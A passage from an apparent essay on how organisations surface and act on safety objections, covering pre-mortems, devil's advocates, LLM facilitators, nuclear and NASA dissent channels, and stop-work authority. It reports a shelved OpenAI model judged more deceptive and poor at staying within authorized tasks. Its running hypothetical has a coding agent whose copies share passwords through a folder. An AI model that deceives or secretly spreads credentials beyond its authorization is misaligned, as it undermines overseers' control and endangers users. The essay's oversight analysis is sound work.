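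Disaster cases are better evidence of how objections get lost than of how many a company should act on. At Cruise, a paralegal could decide alone that a follow-up report to a federal regulator needed no changes. That was a weakness even if it had never caused trouble before, and Cruise could correct it without knowing how often such lapses happen. To decide how many objections to act on, a company needs to know about the ones that warned of harm that never happened.

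### When the company stops, or the danger does not come

Records of disasters also leave out cases in which a company listened. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

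This is evidence that OpenAI does not always put its schedule first. After the July break-in, the company had already paused certain training for two weeks, and it restarted a large training run only on August 28, after tightening its safety and security requirements. It had also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI safety overview.

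But the GPT-6.1 decision differs from the GPT-4o decision in more than its outcome. Some people had doubts about GPT-4o in 2025 even though its tests looked good. GPT-6.1's tests gave a bad result in 2026, and the public record does not show whether anyone had to argue for stopping. The shelving suggests that OpenAI will now act on a failed alignment test. We still don't know whether it would hold back a model that passed every test but "felt" off.

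The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that OpenAI indefinitely postponed an erotic version of ChatGPT after staff and advisers raised concerns about safety and mental health. Investors also had concerns, and the company was moving away from risky consumer products. Because business interests favored the same decision, this apparent success shows little about how much the staff and advisers' objections counted.

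Successful objections are also hard to evaluate. If a company withholds a model, nobody can observe the harm the model would have done. The public record therefore looks the same whether the objector prevented harm or stopped a harmless product. Companies that heed objections may come to think their staff worry too much.

Sometimes a decision-maker rejects an objection and the feared disaster does not happen. When NASA's uncrewed Orion capsule returned from the Moon in 2022, its heat shield lost charred material in more than 100 places. Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places* reports that NASA's inspector general warned a repeat could lead to the loss of the capsule or its crew. For Artemis II, the first flight with astronauts, NASA chose a new path through the atmosphere that it expected to reduce the damage, but Charles Camarda, a former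 astronaut and heat-shield expert, was not convinced, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had the agency's experts go through the data with Camarda in a meeting of more than three hours. Isaacman said at the start that he accepted the decision to fly, so the meeting was more to explain the decision than to reconsider it. Even so, Camarda got a much fuller answer than Miller did at Uber or the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing did. NASA overruled him, and the crew landed safely on April 10, 2026.

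A safe landing says surprisingly little about who was right. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was an even chance that Camarda's side was right, and that the risk of losing the crew was 10 percent if it was and 1 percent if it was not. After the landing, the chance that Camarda's side was right is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99) = 0.48,

hardly less than before. If the capsule had been lost, the chance would have risen to

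0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91.

The chance would fall below 10 percent only after 24 safe flights in a row, the number the shuttle had made before the Challenger disaster.

The condition of the heat shield is better evidence than the crew's survival. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* reports that NASA's first inspections found some loss of charred material but much less than in 2022, as the agency had predicted. A space analyst told WFTV that good photographs were not enough and engineers still needed X-rays and other measurements. The early evidence does not bear out Camarda's doubts about this flight. They may still have been reasonable beforehand, and NASA itself had decided to modify the shield for later flights.

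### Records that would give a base rate

A *base rate* is how often something happens across all relevant cases, including uneventful ones. To find out how often technical objections are right, a company would have to record each one when someone raises it, before anyone knows the outcome. The record should include what the objector wanted done, how likely she thought the danger was, and what the decision-maker answered. Someone would later have to check whether the danger was real, including when the company went ahead and nothing went wrong.

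One check of the shared folder cannot show whether the researcher on the 2:10 a.m. call was right to put the danger at 10 percent. If she and her colleagues make 100 such estimates and about ten of the dangers prove real, the commander has good reason to trust the next estimate. If none do, the commander can discount it without treating anyone as a nuisance.

The company also needs to check a sample of decisions to which nobody objected, in the same way. Otherwise it cannot tell whether it resembles company A or company B. Waiting for disasters would take far too long, because reliably distinguishing a 4 percent risk from a 2 percent risk, by the usual statistical standards, would require about 1,100 decisions with an objection and 1,100 without. If the company instead recorded whether each check found a real fault, and checks found faults in 40 percent of the decisions with an objection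 and 20 percent of those without, it would need about 80 of each.

Objections that people keep to themselves don't appear in any log. To estimate how common they are, someone outside the chain of command could privately ask each participant in a random sample of incident calls whether they had a reason to stop that they didn't mention. The interviewer would have to ask within a day or so, before the outcome changes what people remember thinking, and include calls that ended well.

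Objections that succeeded need a different check. If OpenAI kept testing GPT-6.1 Astra in isolation, it could learn whether the behavior that worried its staff also appears in realistic work. Engineers can likewise rerun a paused agent on a copy of the system with false passwords. Such tests cannot show exactly what would have happened in public, but they could show that the people who stopped a release were right.

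## Pre-mortems, devil's advocates and other ways to draw out objections

Interviews after an incident can reveal an objection that someone withheld, but too late to change the decision. To hear the objection during the incident call, the commander has to ask in a way that gets people to answer. At a conference in 2022, the psychologist Gary Klein gave a class a plan to review and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott (2023), who was in the room, had noticed some odd things in the plan. Klein was demonstrating the problem that his best-known technique, the pre-mortem, is meant to solve.

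### How a pre-mortem works

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps of a premortem. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally consider impolitic to mention. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason in turn until the team has recorded them all. The manager later uses the list to improve the plan. An older version in *The Pre-Mortem* (Klein, 2003) allows about an hour and has the leader pretend to see the disaster in a crystal ball.

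When a leader asks whether anyone sees a problem, the person who answers becomes an opponent of the plan. In a pre-mortem, the leader declares that the plan has failed and asks everyone to explain why, so the person with nothing to say looks bad. McDermott remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful when Klein did this at a kickoff meeting some twenty years earlier. The exercise also relaxes the unstated rule that people need solid data before they raise a problem, since nobody expects proof of an imaginary failure.

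In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software to help the military plan air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

A pre-mortem normally improves a plan the group has already decided to carry out. Koller and Lovallo, who write about business decisions, explain that it is not designed to change the decision to go ahead, and that people are more willing to take part for that reason. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that most plans would be "tweaked" rather than abandoned. This is a serious limitation during an incident, when the useful answer may be to stop. A commander who borrows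 the technique has to tell the group at the start that the decision itself is open.

### What the trials measured

Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for it by 30 percent. He cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons people gave and did not assess their quality. Someone who would otherwise list ten reasons might list thirteen, and all three extra ones could be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues compared an event that people imagined as certain with one that might happen, which is why the leader of a pre-mortem says the plan *has* failed.

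In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the whole pre-mortem technique. They asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu, using one of five methods. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the experiment could not show whether the plan would have worked. On an incident call, the later rise in confidence could even be harmful if an untested fix reassures people.

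Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, used a scenario closer to an AI incident, in which a university gave everyone five days to change their e-mail passwords after a possible security breach. Among 53 students, those who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence in this plan than those who imagined its success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, 43 students lost about as much confidence doing a pre-mortem alone as in a group, but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

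The best evidence that pre-mortems produce better objections, and not just more of them, comes from a trial that Gallop and Bischoff published in 2016. They divided 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Senior faculty scored the results, and the pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the risks that had taken people by surprise in the historical case behind the scenario. Gallop reports in *How to Catch a Black Swan* that the pre-mortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

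*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports less encouraging findings. In four studies, 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, but they blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results. The participants worked alone on personal goals, so this may not apply to engineers. Still, an incident team could fill its list with outside causes, such as unreliable vendors or careless customers, and leave out flaws in its own plan.

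None of these trials took place during a live incident. Field exercises with 52 Army cadets came closer in that the cadets had little time to plan. Their teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less with a pre-mortem than with the standard military method, and took no longer. Nobody has shown that pre-mortems improve the outcomes of real projects or incident decisions. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), a guide that recommends the technique, acknowledges the lack of evidence on outcomes.

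### Critics by appointment

A *devil's advocate* is someone the group appoints to argue against its plan. In *dialectical inquiry*, someone builds a complete rival plan from opposite assumptions, which the group then debates. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the experiments on both in a meta-analysis. People made better decisions after a devil's advocate's critique than after an unchallenged expert recommendation. The results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. In many of the experiments, students working alone received written critiques, so the results show that criticism helps people think but provide little evidence about what happens when a colleague delivers it in a meeting.

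In 1986, David Schweiger and colleagues compared groups that sought consensus with groups that used either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, in which two subgroups argue for opposing plans. Both methods led to better recommendations than consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. That difference matters to a team that will be on call together the following week.

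In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than appointed devil's advocates did, and that a devil's advocate could even prompt people to think of more support for their original view. The experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether groups reached the right decision. A year later, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement also did more than a devil's advocate to make groups look for evidence against their preferred choice.

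Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the evidence on devil's advocates mixed. One reason may be that people argue badly for things they don't believe, as earlier research summarized in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) found. Listeners can also dismiss the argument as part of the job. Collins also describes a 1995 experiment in which Garold Stasser and colleagues told groups which member was the expert on each topic. The groups then brought up more of the facts that only one person knew. A commander can point out someone's expertise in one sentence, for example by saying that the researcher tested the agent before its release.

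On the 2:10 a.m. call, then, appointing the lawyer to argue against the plan would be a poor substitute for finding out that the researcher already disagrees with it. An appointed critic is more useful when the group has no real dissenter to find.

### Language models as critics

A language model can play devil's advocate in place of a person, who might risk their career or annoy colleagues by criticizing every plan. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with groups that were making predictions with advice from another AI system. When the language model argued against that system's recommendation, groups showed signs of becoming better at judging when to rely on the advice.

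Later experiments gave models a wider role. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups, totaling 1,475 people, to choose a city for a sports event. In this hidden-profile task, each member's own facts favored the same wrong city. Some groups had no help, some saw one message encouraging them to share what they knew, and others had a person or OpenAI's GPT-4o as a facilitator. GPT-4o got groups to share more information, but neither it nor the human facilitators significantly improved the decisions.

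*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a language model as facilitator. In the experiment, 138 groups of three strangers chose a job candidate by text chat. After each new message, the model scored how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate, and it stepped in only if one of the scores was above 70 out of 100. It was not told which candidate was right. Without the model's help, 15 of 46 groups (33 percent) agreed on the right candidate, compared with 52 of 92 (57 percent) with it.

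The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the devil's advocate, because every assisted group could receive all three kinds of help. Success also required a unanimous vote, and the model made unanimity much more likely. Some groups may therefore have succeeded because they settled their differences, whereas an incident call that agrees too soon needs more disagreement. The task also made objections easier to draw out, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate and the group disagreed from the start. An incident call is more like Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, because what most people can see supports the same plan.

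*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups whose members differed in rank. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" who had reason to prefer a safe option and one "junior" who had reason to prefer a bold one. Every group made one decision without AI and one with a model that raised counterarguments after every eight messages. In half of the groups, the junior could also send the model a private objection, which the model reworded and posted as its own.

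With counterarguments alone, juniors felt more satisfied with the decision and less marginalized, but no safer disagreeing. They felt less safe when the AI relayed their opinions in its own words, rating their psychological safety at 3.17 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.25 without AI. One junior described feeling intimidated when the group paid no attention to the reworded opinion. A senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80 percent of the time. Only a dozen juniors tried each version, and the tasks had no correct answer, so the results are better evidence of how people felt than of how good their decisions were.

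The juniors may have gained something like Asch's single ally. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which tested a similar critic, one junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another wondered whether the critic was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

A company could reasonably let a model suggest ways a plan might fail, after people have written down their own. It should not route an engineer's objection through the model, because the commander would no longer see the engineer's name and experience, which are reasons to take the objection seriously. It should also avoid using the model under investigation, or a closely related one, to judge whether the model under investigation is safe to leave running.

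### Training people to speak up

Airlines began training crews to speak up after accidents in which someone had noticed the danger. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough. Investigators recommended training crew members in assertiveness and captains in participative management. This became part of *crew resource management*, which teaches crews to share information, divide work and challenge mistakes. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of these programs. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently afterward, especially in simulators, but the reviewers could not establish whether it had made flying safer.

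Hospitals borrowed aviation's *two-challenge rule*. A person who sees a danger says so, and says so again if the answer doesn't resolve her concern. If the second challenge also fails, she goes to someone else with authority or, where the rules allow, acts herself. The rule helps with softened objections because the speaker decides beforehand that one polite hint isn't enough. On an incident call, a researcher's second challenge could be "I still think we should pause the agent. What would have to be true for you to agree?"

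In a 2009 study, May Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the rule to 40 anesthesia residents between two simulated operations. The residents challenged senior doctors more often and more clearly in the second operation, but the study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Randomized trials of training in speaking up have given conflicting results. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) gave practicing anesthesiologists a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation in which colleagues made questionable decisions. Among the 71 they analyzed, those who had already taken the workshop were no more likely to speak up. A year later, Zeev Friedman and colleagues reported that trainees taught to challenge authority did so better in a simulated emergency than those who had not been.

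Trainees may have more to learn than experienced doctors, or the second course may have been better. In interviews, the anesthesiologists in the 2016 trial said they held back partly because they were unsure about the problem and respected the other person's experience. A course in phrasing doesn't remove either reason. An AI company shouldn't expect a single workshop to change what its senior engineers do during an incident, and it should train incident commanders to respond well to a challenge as seriously as it trains engineers to make one.

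### Cheaper changes to the call

A commander can prevent an information cascade by having people write down their views before anyone speaks. They should write their reasons as well as their verdicts. In 2010, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned the other group members' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that followed and made worse decisions.

She can also speak last, given what the experiments on directive leaders found. There is less evidence that speaking last is enough, and it achieves little if everyone already knows what she wants.

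"Any objections?" is a weak question because silence counts as a no. Stanley Reinartz asked for objections on the Challenger call and heard none. Silence doesn't answer "What would make us stop?", and even a supporter of the plan can answer it without being disloyal. For example, the security engineer might say he would stop the agent if one of the stolen passwords turned up anywhere else. The researcher, who knows where to look, could then speak up to help with his test. I know of no trial that compares the two questions, so this is my judgment.

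The number of reasons also matters. Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either 3 or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing in an exam. The effect on their confidence depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came. Someone who struggles to find a twelfth way for a plan to fail may conclude that the plan is fairly safe, so a commander does better to ask for two or three.

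### A ten-minute version for an incident call

By 2:20 a.m. on the hypothetical call, the group is ready to block the server and leave the agent running until morning. The commander can test that plan in ten minutes, but she should order the block first, because nobody disputes it and it shouldn't wait for a discussion.

| Minutes | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The commander orders the block, says who knows what, and announces: "It is 7 a.m. and this plan has failed badly. Why?" | Experiments support naming experts and assuming failure; acting on the block first is judgment |
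| 1–3 | Everyone writes up to three reasons alone, with a rough chance, a quick check and what they want done | Experiments and the cascade model support writing first; the two-minute limit and the format are judgment |
| 3–5 | Everyone posts at the same moment. If a note asks for a pause that the group can easily undo, the commander pauses the agent for the rest of the exercise | Judgment, supported by the cost comparison below |
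| 5–7 | The group discusses facts that only one person knew, and the commander asks their owners whether they mean "stop" | Experiments show that groups neglect such facts; this remedy is judgment |
| 7–8 | The group answers "What would make us stop, and what would let us restart?" | Judgment |
| 8–9 | The commander gives her view for the first time and decides | Experiments show that early preferences do harm; speaking last is a plausible remedy |
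| 9–10 | Someone reads the decision back, and anyone who objected corrects the record | Judgment |

At 2:23 the six notes might look like this, with each person's most important reason.

| Who | Why the plan failed | Chance | Quick check | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Requests began at 1:40, half an hour before the alert, so the agent already had passwords | 5% | Search the server's log | Not sure |
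| Security engineer | The agent used a password it got before the block | 3% | Look for unusual logins | Block only |
| Product manager | The block broke customers' overnight jobs | 20% | Ask the support desk | Keep running |
| Lawyer | Nobody saved the logs, so we couldn't tell customers what happened | 10% | Save them now | No view |
| Researcher | Copies of the agent shared passwords through a folder. I saw this in testing, but I'm not sure about this version | 10% | Look in the folder | Pause |
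| Commander | We all went to bed and nobody watched the agent | 10% | Name someone | Leaves blank until minute 8 |

Three people had separately thought that passwords might have left before the block. All three had seen the same alert, so their notes aren't independent evidence, but the researcher now knows that others share her concern. The on-call engineer's fact also makes hers more important, because the agent had half an hour in which it could have put something in the folder. Neither fact had come up in the first ten minutes of the call.

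The record of the decision can be short:

> The agent was paused at 2:23 during the discussion, and at 2:29 the pause continued. The researcher and on-call engineer will check the shared folder and server log by 2:45. The security engineer will replace every password the agent requested, and the lawyer will save the logs. The agent will restart only if the folder is clear and the new passwords work. The product manager objected that a pause until morning could cost $200,000. The commander answered that the expected loss from continuing is ten times that.

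The percentages are rough, and the exercise may inflate them, because explaining how something happened makes it seem more likely. But the decision doesn't require precise estimates, because 10 percent is far above the threshold for a pause, and the folder check will soon provide better evidence than anyone's guess.

### How the exercise goes wrong

The most dangerous mistake is to talk while the harm continues. Suppose the possible loss of $20 million and the $200,000 cost of a pause both build up evenly over the five hours until morning. At a 10 percent chance of danger, ten minutes of discussion costs an average of about $67,000 with the agent running and about $7,000 with it stopped. The group should therefore stop the agent before discussing a doubtful case, unless stopping is itself dangerous. Formal authority determines who may order that stop without the commander's agreement.

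Teams can also treat the exercise as a formality. Product on Purpose warns against listing five risks and doing nothing about them, and against using a pre-mortem to justify a decision already made. A company can check for this by counting how often the exercise changes a decision. If it changed one decision in ten on average, 30 decisions in a row without a change would happen only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ = 0.042). Such a run could also mean that the first plans were excellent, so somebody should check a few of the rejected reasons before dropping the exercise.

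A permanent critic soon becomes easy to ignore. If the same person or model objects to every plan, the commander learns nothing about the current plan from another objection. The written notes avoid part of this problem because the commander can see who actually disagrees tonight and ask that person to make the case. If none of the six notes contains a substantive objection, she can appoint a critic for two minutes, preferably someone who knows the system well enough to find a real fault.

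Using the procedure for every alert would wear people out, and Product on Purpose describes it as unnecessary for decisions that are easy to reverse. It is most useful when the group intends to leave a suspect system running or to restart one. A team usually has time for Klein's full hour before a restart, because the system is already stopped. OpenAI had about two days to hold such a session before it resumed tests on July 7, though getting a useful answer would probably have required someone in the room who had seen the message board.

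## Formal channels for objections and the authority to stop

On the 2:10 a.m. call, the commander heard the researcher's objection and kept the agent paused. If the commander had let it run, the researcher would have needed the right to make someone else review the decision or to stop the agent herself. Nuclear regulators, space agencies and oil companies give their staff one or both of these rights. AI companies have mostly adopted the right to a review.

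How much a dissent channel helps depends on its rules: who may file an objection, who must answer and by when, whether that person also made the original decision, what goes on record, and whether the objector can appeal. During an incident, the most important rule is whether the disputed activity is put on hold until the objection is answered.

### The nuclear regulator's process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has one of the best-documented channels for objections. Staff can file a *non-concurrence* against a draft document, or a *differing professional opinion* against a position the agency has already adopted. Under the directive on differing professional opinions (NRC, 2023), nearly all employees and contractors can file one, though contractors cannot appeal.

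The filer submits a form that describes the position she disagrees with, what will happen if the NRC keeps it, and what she would do instead. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and may suggest experts for the panel that will review it. These filings cannot be anonymous, but a manager can file for someone who wants to stay unnamed. The panel's members must be independent of the issue. They report to a senior manager, who must give the filer a decision and the reasons for it. If she still disagrees, she can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

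The directive set a goal of 135 business days for a decision and 77 more for an appeal, about ten months in all. Officials are supposed to act on a filing that seems to involve an immediate danger to the public, but filing does not by itself suspend anything. Staff file a non-concurrence before a decision is final, but *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reports that even then, a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign the document before anyone had evaluated the objection.

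*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The license let the reactor run for 10 days with one generator, and the NRC extended this to 21 days and then to as many as 62. Agency staff filed differing professional opinions against the extensions. Under the 2023 goal, the answer to an objection filed on the first of those 62 days could have arrived about four months after the period ended.

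Few people use the process. The NRC (2014) counted 28 filings since 2004 and 24 decisions, but did not report how often a filing changed the agency's position. It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had improved the final decision. The survey excluded filers who had left the agency, perhaps because of how it treated them.

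Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a much unhappier group. About three quarters of the objectors in that survey reported poor performance reviews afterward, 63 percent felt excluded from work, and only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. They had apparently filed non-concurrences, which hold up documents that the filers' colleagues are trying to finish, and this may explain some of the difference.

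Fear also keeps some people from using either process. A study in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) reports that about 62 percent of employees would be willing to use them and about 15 percent would not. Of those unwilling, 82 percent (about 12 percent of all employees) gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. The study also describes a 2010 audit in which the agency's inspector general found several employees whose performance scores had dropped right after they filed a non-concurrence, though the auditors could not show that the filings had caused the drop.

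The NRC blacked out the filers' answers in the study because there were so few of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* acknowledges that one of the hidden results could come from a single person. The surveys of all staff are more reliable. The share who thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015, but did not change significantly after 2009.

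### What the process is for

Harrison collected more than 400 complaints and concerns about the two processes. Filers mostly worried that the processes didn't work, while the managers who decided cases mostly worried about the time they took. His interviewees largely agreed that the NRC would keep both processes even if no filing ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. Hearings have some value to employees, but they make reactors safer only if they sometimes change what the agency does.

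The written record can be useful even when the objector loses. In one paper asking the commissioners to approve changes to reactor oversight, NRC staff attached a colleague's non-concurrence and the manager's reply. The commissioners could therefore read the objection itself rather than a summary, although the public could not see it. Outsiders can also ask for such records. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior members of Congress asked the NRC for every formal objection its staff had filed against its current reforms, along with management's answers.

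After years of complaints about delay, the NRC has tried to speed up the process. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes nuclear energy, held a workshop on the agency's culture that included a session on improving the process. Participants included former commissioners, senior leaders and staff. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the NRC now aims to decide a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15. Reviewers will work on nothing else until they finish, and a screening tool ranks each issue by importance to safety.

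The first two non-concurrences handled this way took an average of 7.5 business days. Two cases cannot show whether the faster reviews are as thorough, and the person screening an issue could misrank it if they don't understand it. Still, the change shows that much of the old delay came from reviewers fitting the work around their normal jobs. Even at the new pace, an answer takes a week or more, which is too slow for an incident commander who has to decide in minutes.

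### NASA's formal dissent and technical authority

The board that investigated the Columbia disaster recommended that NASA give control of technical requirements to engineers who did not answer to the shuttle program for cost and schedule. NASA now has a separate chain of *technical authorities* for engineering, safety, and crew health. A program manager still runs the flight, but needs these authorities to agree before accepting a serious safety risk. The people who will bear the risk, such as the astronauts, must also consent, either themselves or through someone who speaks for them.

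NASA also has a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or declare a formal dissent, which goes to the next level of management and can go as high as NASA's administrator. If there is time, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, where they differ, and what each recommends. In an emergency, they can present the dispute orally and document it later. This process would have made going to the next level part of the job for Rodney Rocha, who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing but did not want to jump the chain of command.

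In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well, but the process would have deserved credit either way, because Griffin knew who objected and why. The officials who launched Challenger did not know that anyone still objected.

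The 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft was a less flattering example. Several thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the space station in June, and NASA and Boeing argued for more than two months about whether it could safely take them home. Against Boeing's advice, NASA decided in August to bring Starliner back empty. It landed safely the next month, and the astronauts returned on another company's spacecraft in March 2025.

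NASA released its investigation in February 2026 and classified the flight as its most serious type of mishap. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership rather than hardware. He said NASA's desire for two companies that could fly astronauts had influenced engineering decisions, and that disagreements over how to bring the crew home had led to unprofessional conduct. Some interviewees described shouting in meetings and said managers dismissed views that did not fit the result they wanted.

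After twenty years of formal dissent, it was therefore still not easy to disagree. But NASA eventually made the cautious decision, against the wishes of a major contractor, and its independent engineers and safety staff had a recognized role in it. Formal dissent seems to work best when a decision can be delayed. The process may have worked better for the final decision because NASA had weeks to gather evidence and hear people out. Before the launch and during the docking, staff had less time and the flight had more momentum.

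### Stop-work authority

*Stop-work authority* lets a worker halt a job immediately and discuss the reasons later. US federal rules adopted in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico, require offshore oil companies to provide it. Anyone on an offshore facility may stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Others must obey at once, and the person in charge of the work makes sure that it stops safely. Work can resume only when the person with *ultimate work authority*, whom the company must name in advance, decides in writing that the danger is absent or has passed.

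Under these rules, a worker needs only a reasonable fear of serious harm to stop a job, while the person who restarts it must judge that the danger is gone. The burden of proof therefore shifts to those who want to continue, but only after someone has spoken up.

A right to stop work does little for people who are afraid to use it. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, had already told its workers that they could interrupt unsafe work. But the New York Times reported in 2010 that only about half of the workers interviewed on the rig, in a survey weeks before the explosion, felt able to report risky situations without fear of reprisal. Workers also have to recognize a danger before they will stop a job, and the crew misread a crucial pressure test on the day of the explosion.

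On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if the two of them haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point. Most pulls take only a few seconds of the team leader's time, so workers can pull the cord over small doubts. An AI company could do the same when a short delay is harmless. But an AI agent can copy a password in much less time than a car takes to move down a line, so during an incident the system should usually stop first and restart if the check finds nothing.

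For incidents, a company needs an authority to stop that is followed by a quick review, and a slower channel for disagreements the review does not settle. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes both for a hypothetical government project to build very powerful AI. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. A separate dissent channel would have to resolve each concern, not just record it, and a surrogate could represent objectors to keep them anonymous.

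Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests an emergency message system modeled on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, the average delivery time fell from nine and a half hours to under one, because messages had a prepared route that took priority over other traffic. In a version described in 1979, any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it on, so a single agency could still have delayed a warning.

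### From a red team's finding to a release decision

A red team's findings can get weaker at every step from the tester's notes to the executive who approves a release. Suppose the researcher and her colleagues ran the coding agent 400 times before its release, and in three runs it left passwords where other copies of the agent could find them. Her notes describe exactly what happened. The test report puts the behavior at "under 1 percent of runs" and lists it near the end, because it fits none of the dangers in the company's safety policy. An engineer then adds an instruction telling the agent not to share passwords, and the summary for executives describes the problem as "mitigated", although nobody has repeated the 400 runs.

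All of these statements are accurate or nearly so, but an executive who reads only the summary has no reason to delay. The percentage hides the most. If customers give the agent 20,000 tasks a day that resemble the tests, three failures in 400 correspond to

20,000 × 3/400 = 150

failures a day. With so few test failures, the true number could plausibly lie anywhere between about 30 and 440. The executive needs to see that range and to know that the fix is untested.

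Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody had listed in advance. Red teams find such dangers, but a finding outside the listed categories has no threshold that would automatically delay the release. In 2025, the testers who thought GPT-4o felt "slightly off" had this problem.

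Outside testers don't depend on the company for promotion, but they usually depend on it for access to the model, and they may not control what they publish. METR, which later examined the Hugging Face break-in, tested GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025. METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, a condition it said applied to none of the other reports on its website. A company has legitimate secrets to protect, such as how its safeguards work, but readers can't tell whether it cut a sentence to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment. A better contract would let the company remove specified kinds of secrets but let the testers publish their conclusion and say that something was removed.

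A company could borrow the NRC's practice of attaching an objection to the decision paper. If the researcher thinks the agent should not be released, she would write half a page, which would go to whoever approves the release, with her name and a written answer. After the release, the commander could search for past objections to the agent at 2:10 a.m. and find the shared folder in a minute, even if the researcher was not on the call. The team could also agree before testing starts on which results would delay the release, since it is harder to explain away a result that everyone has already called unacceptable.

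### What AI companies have published

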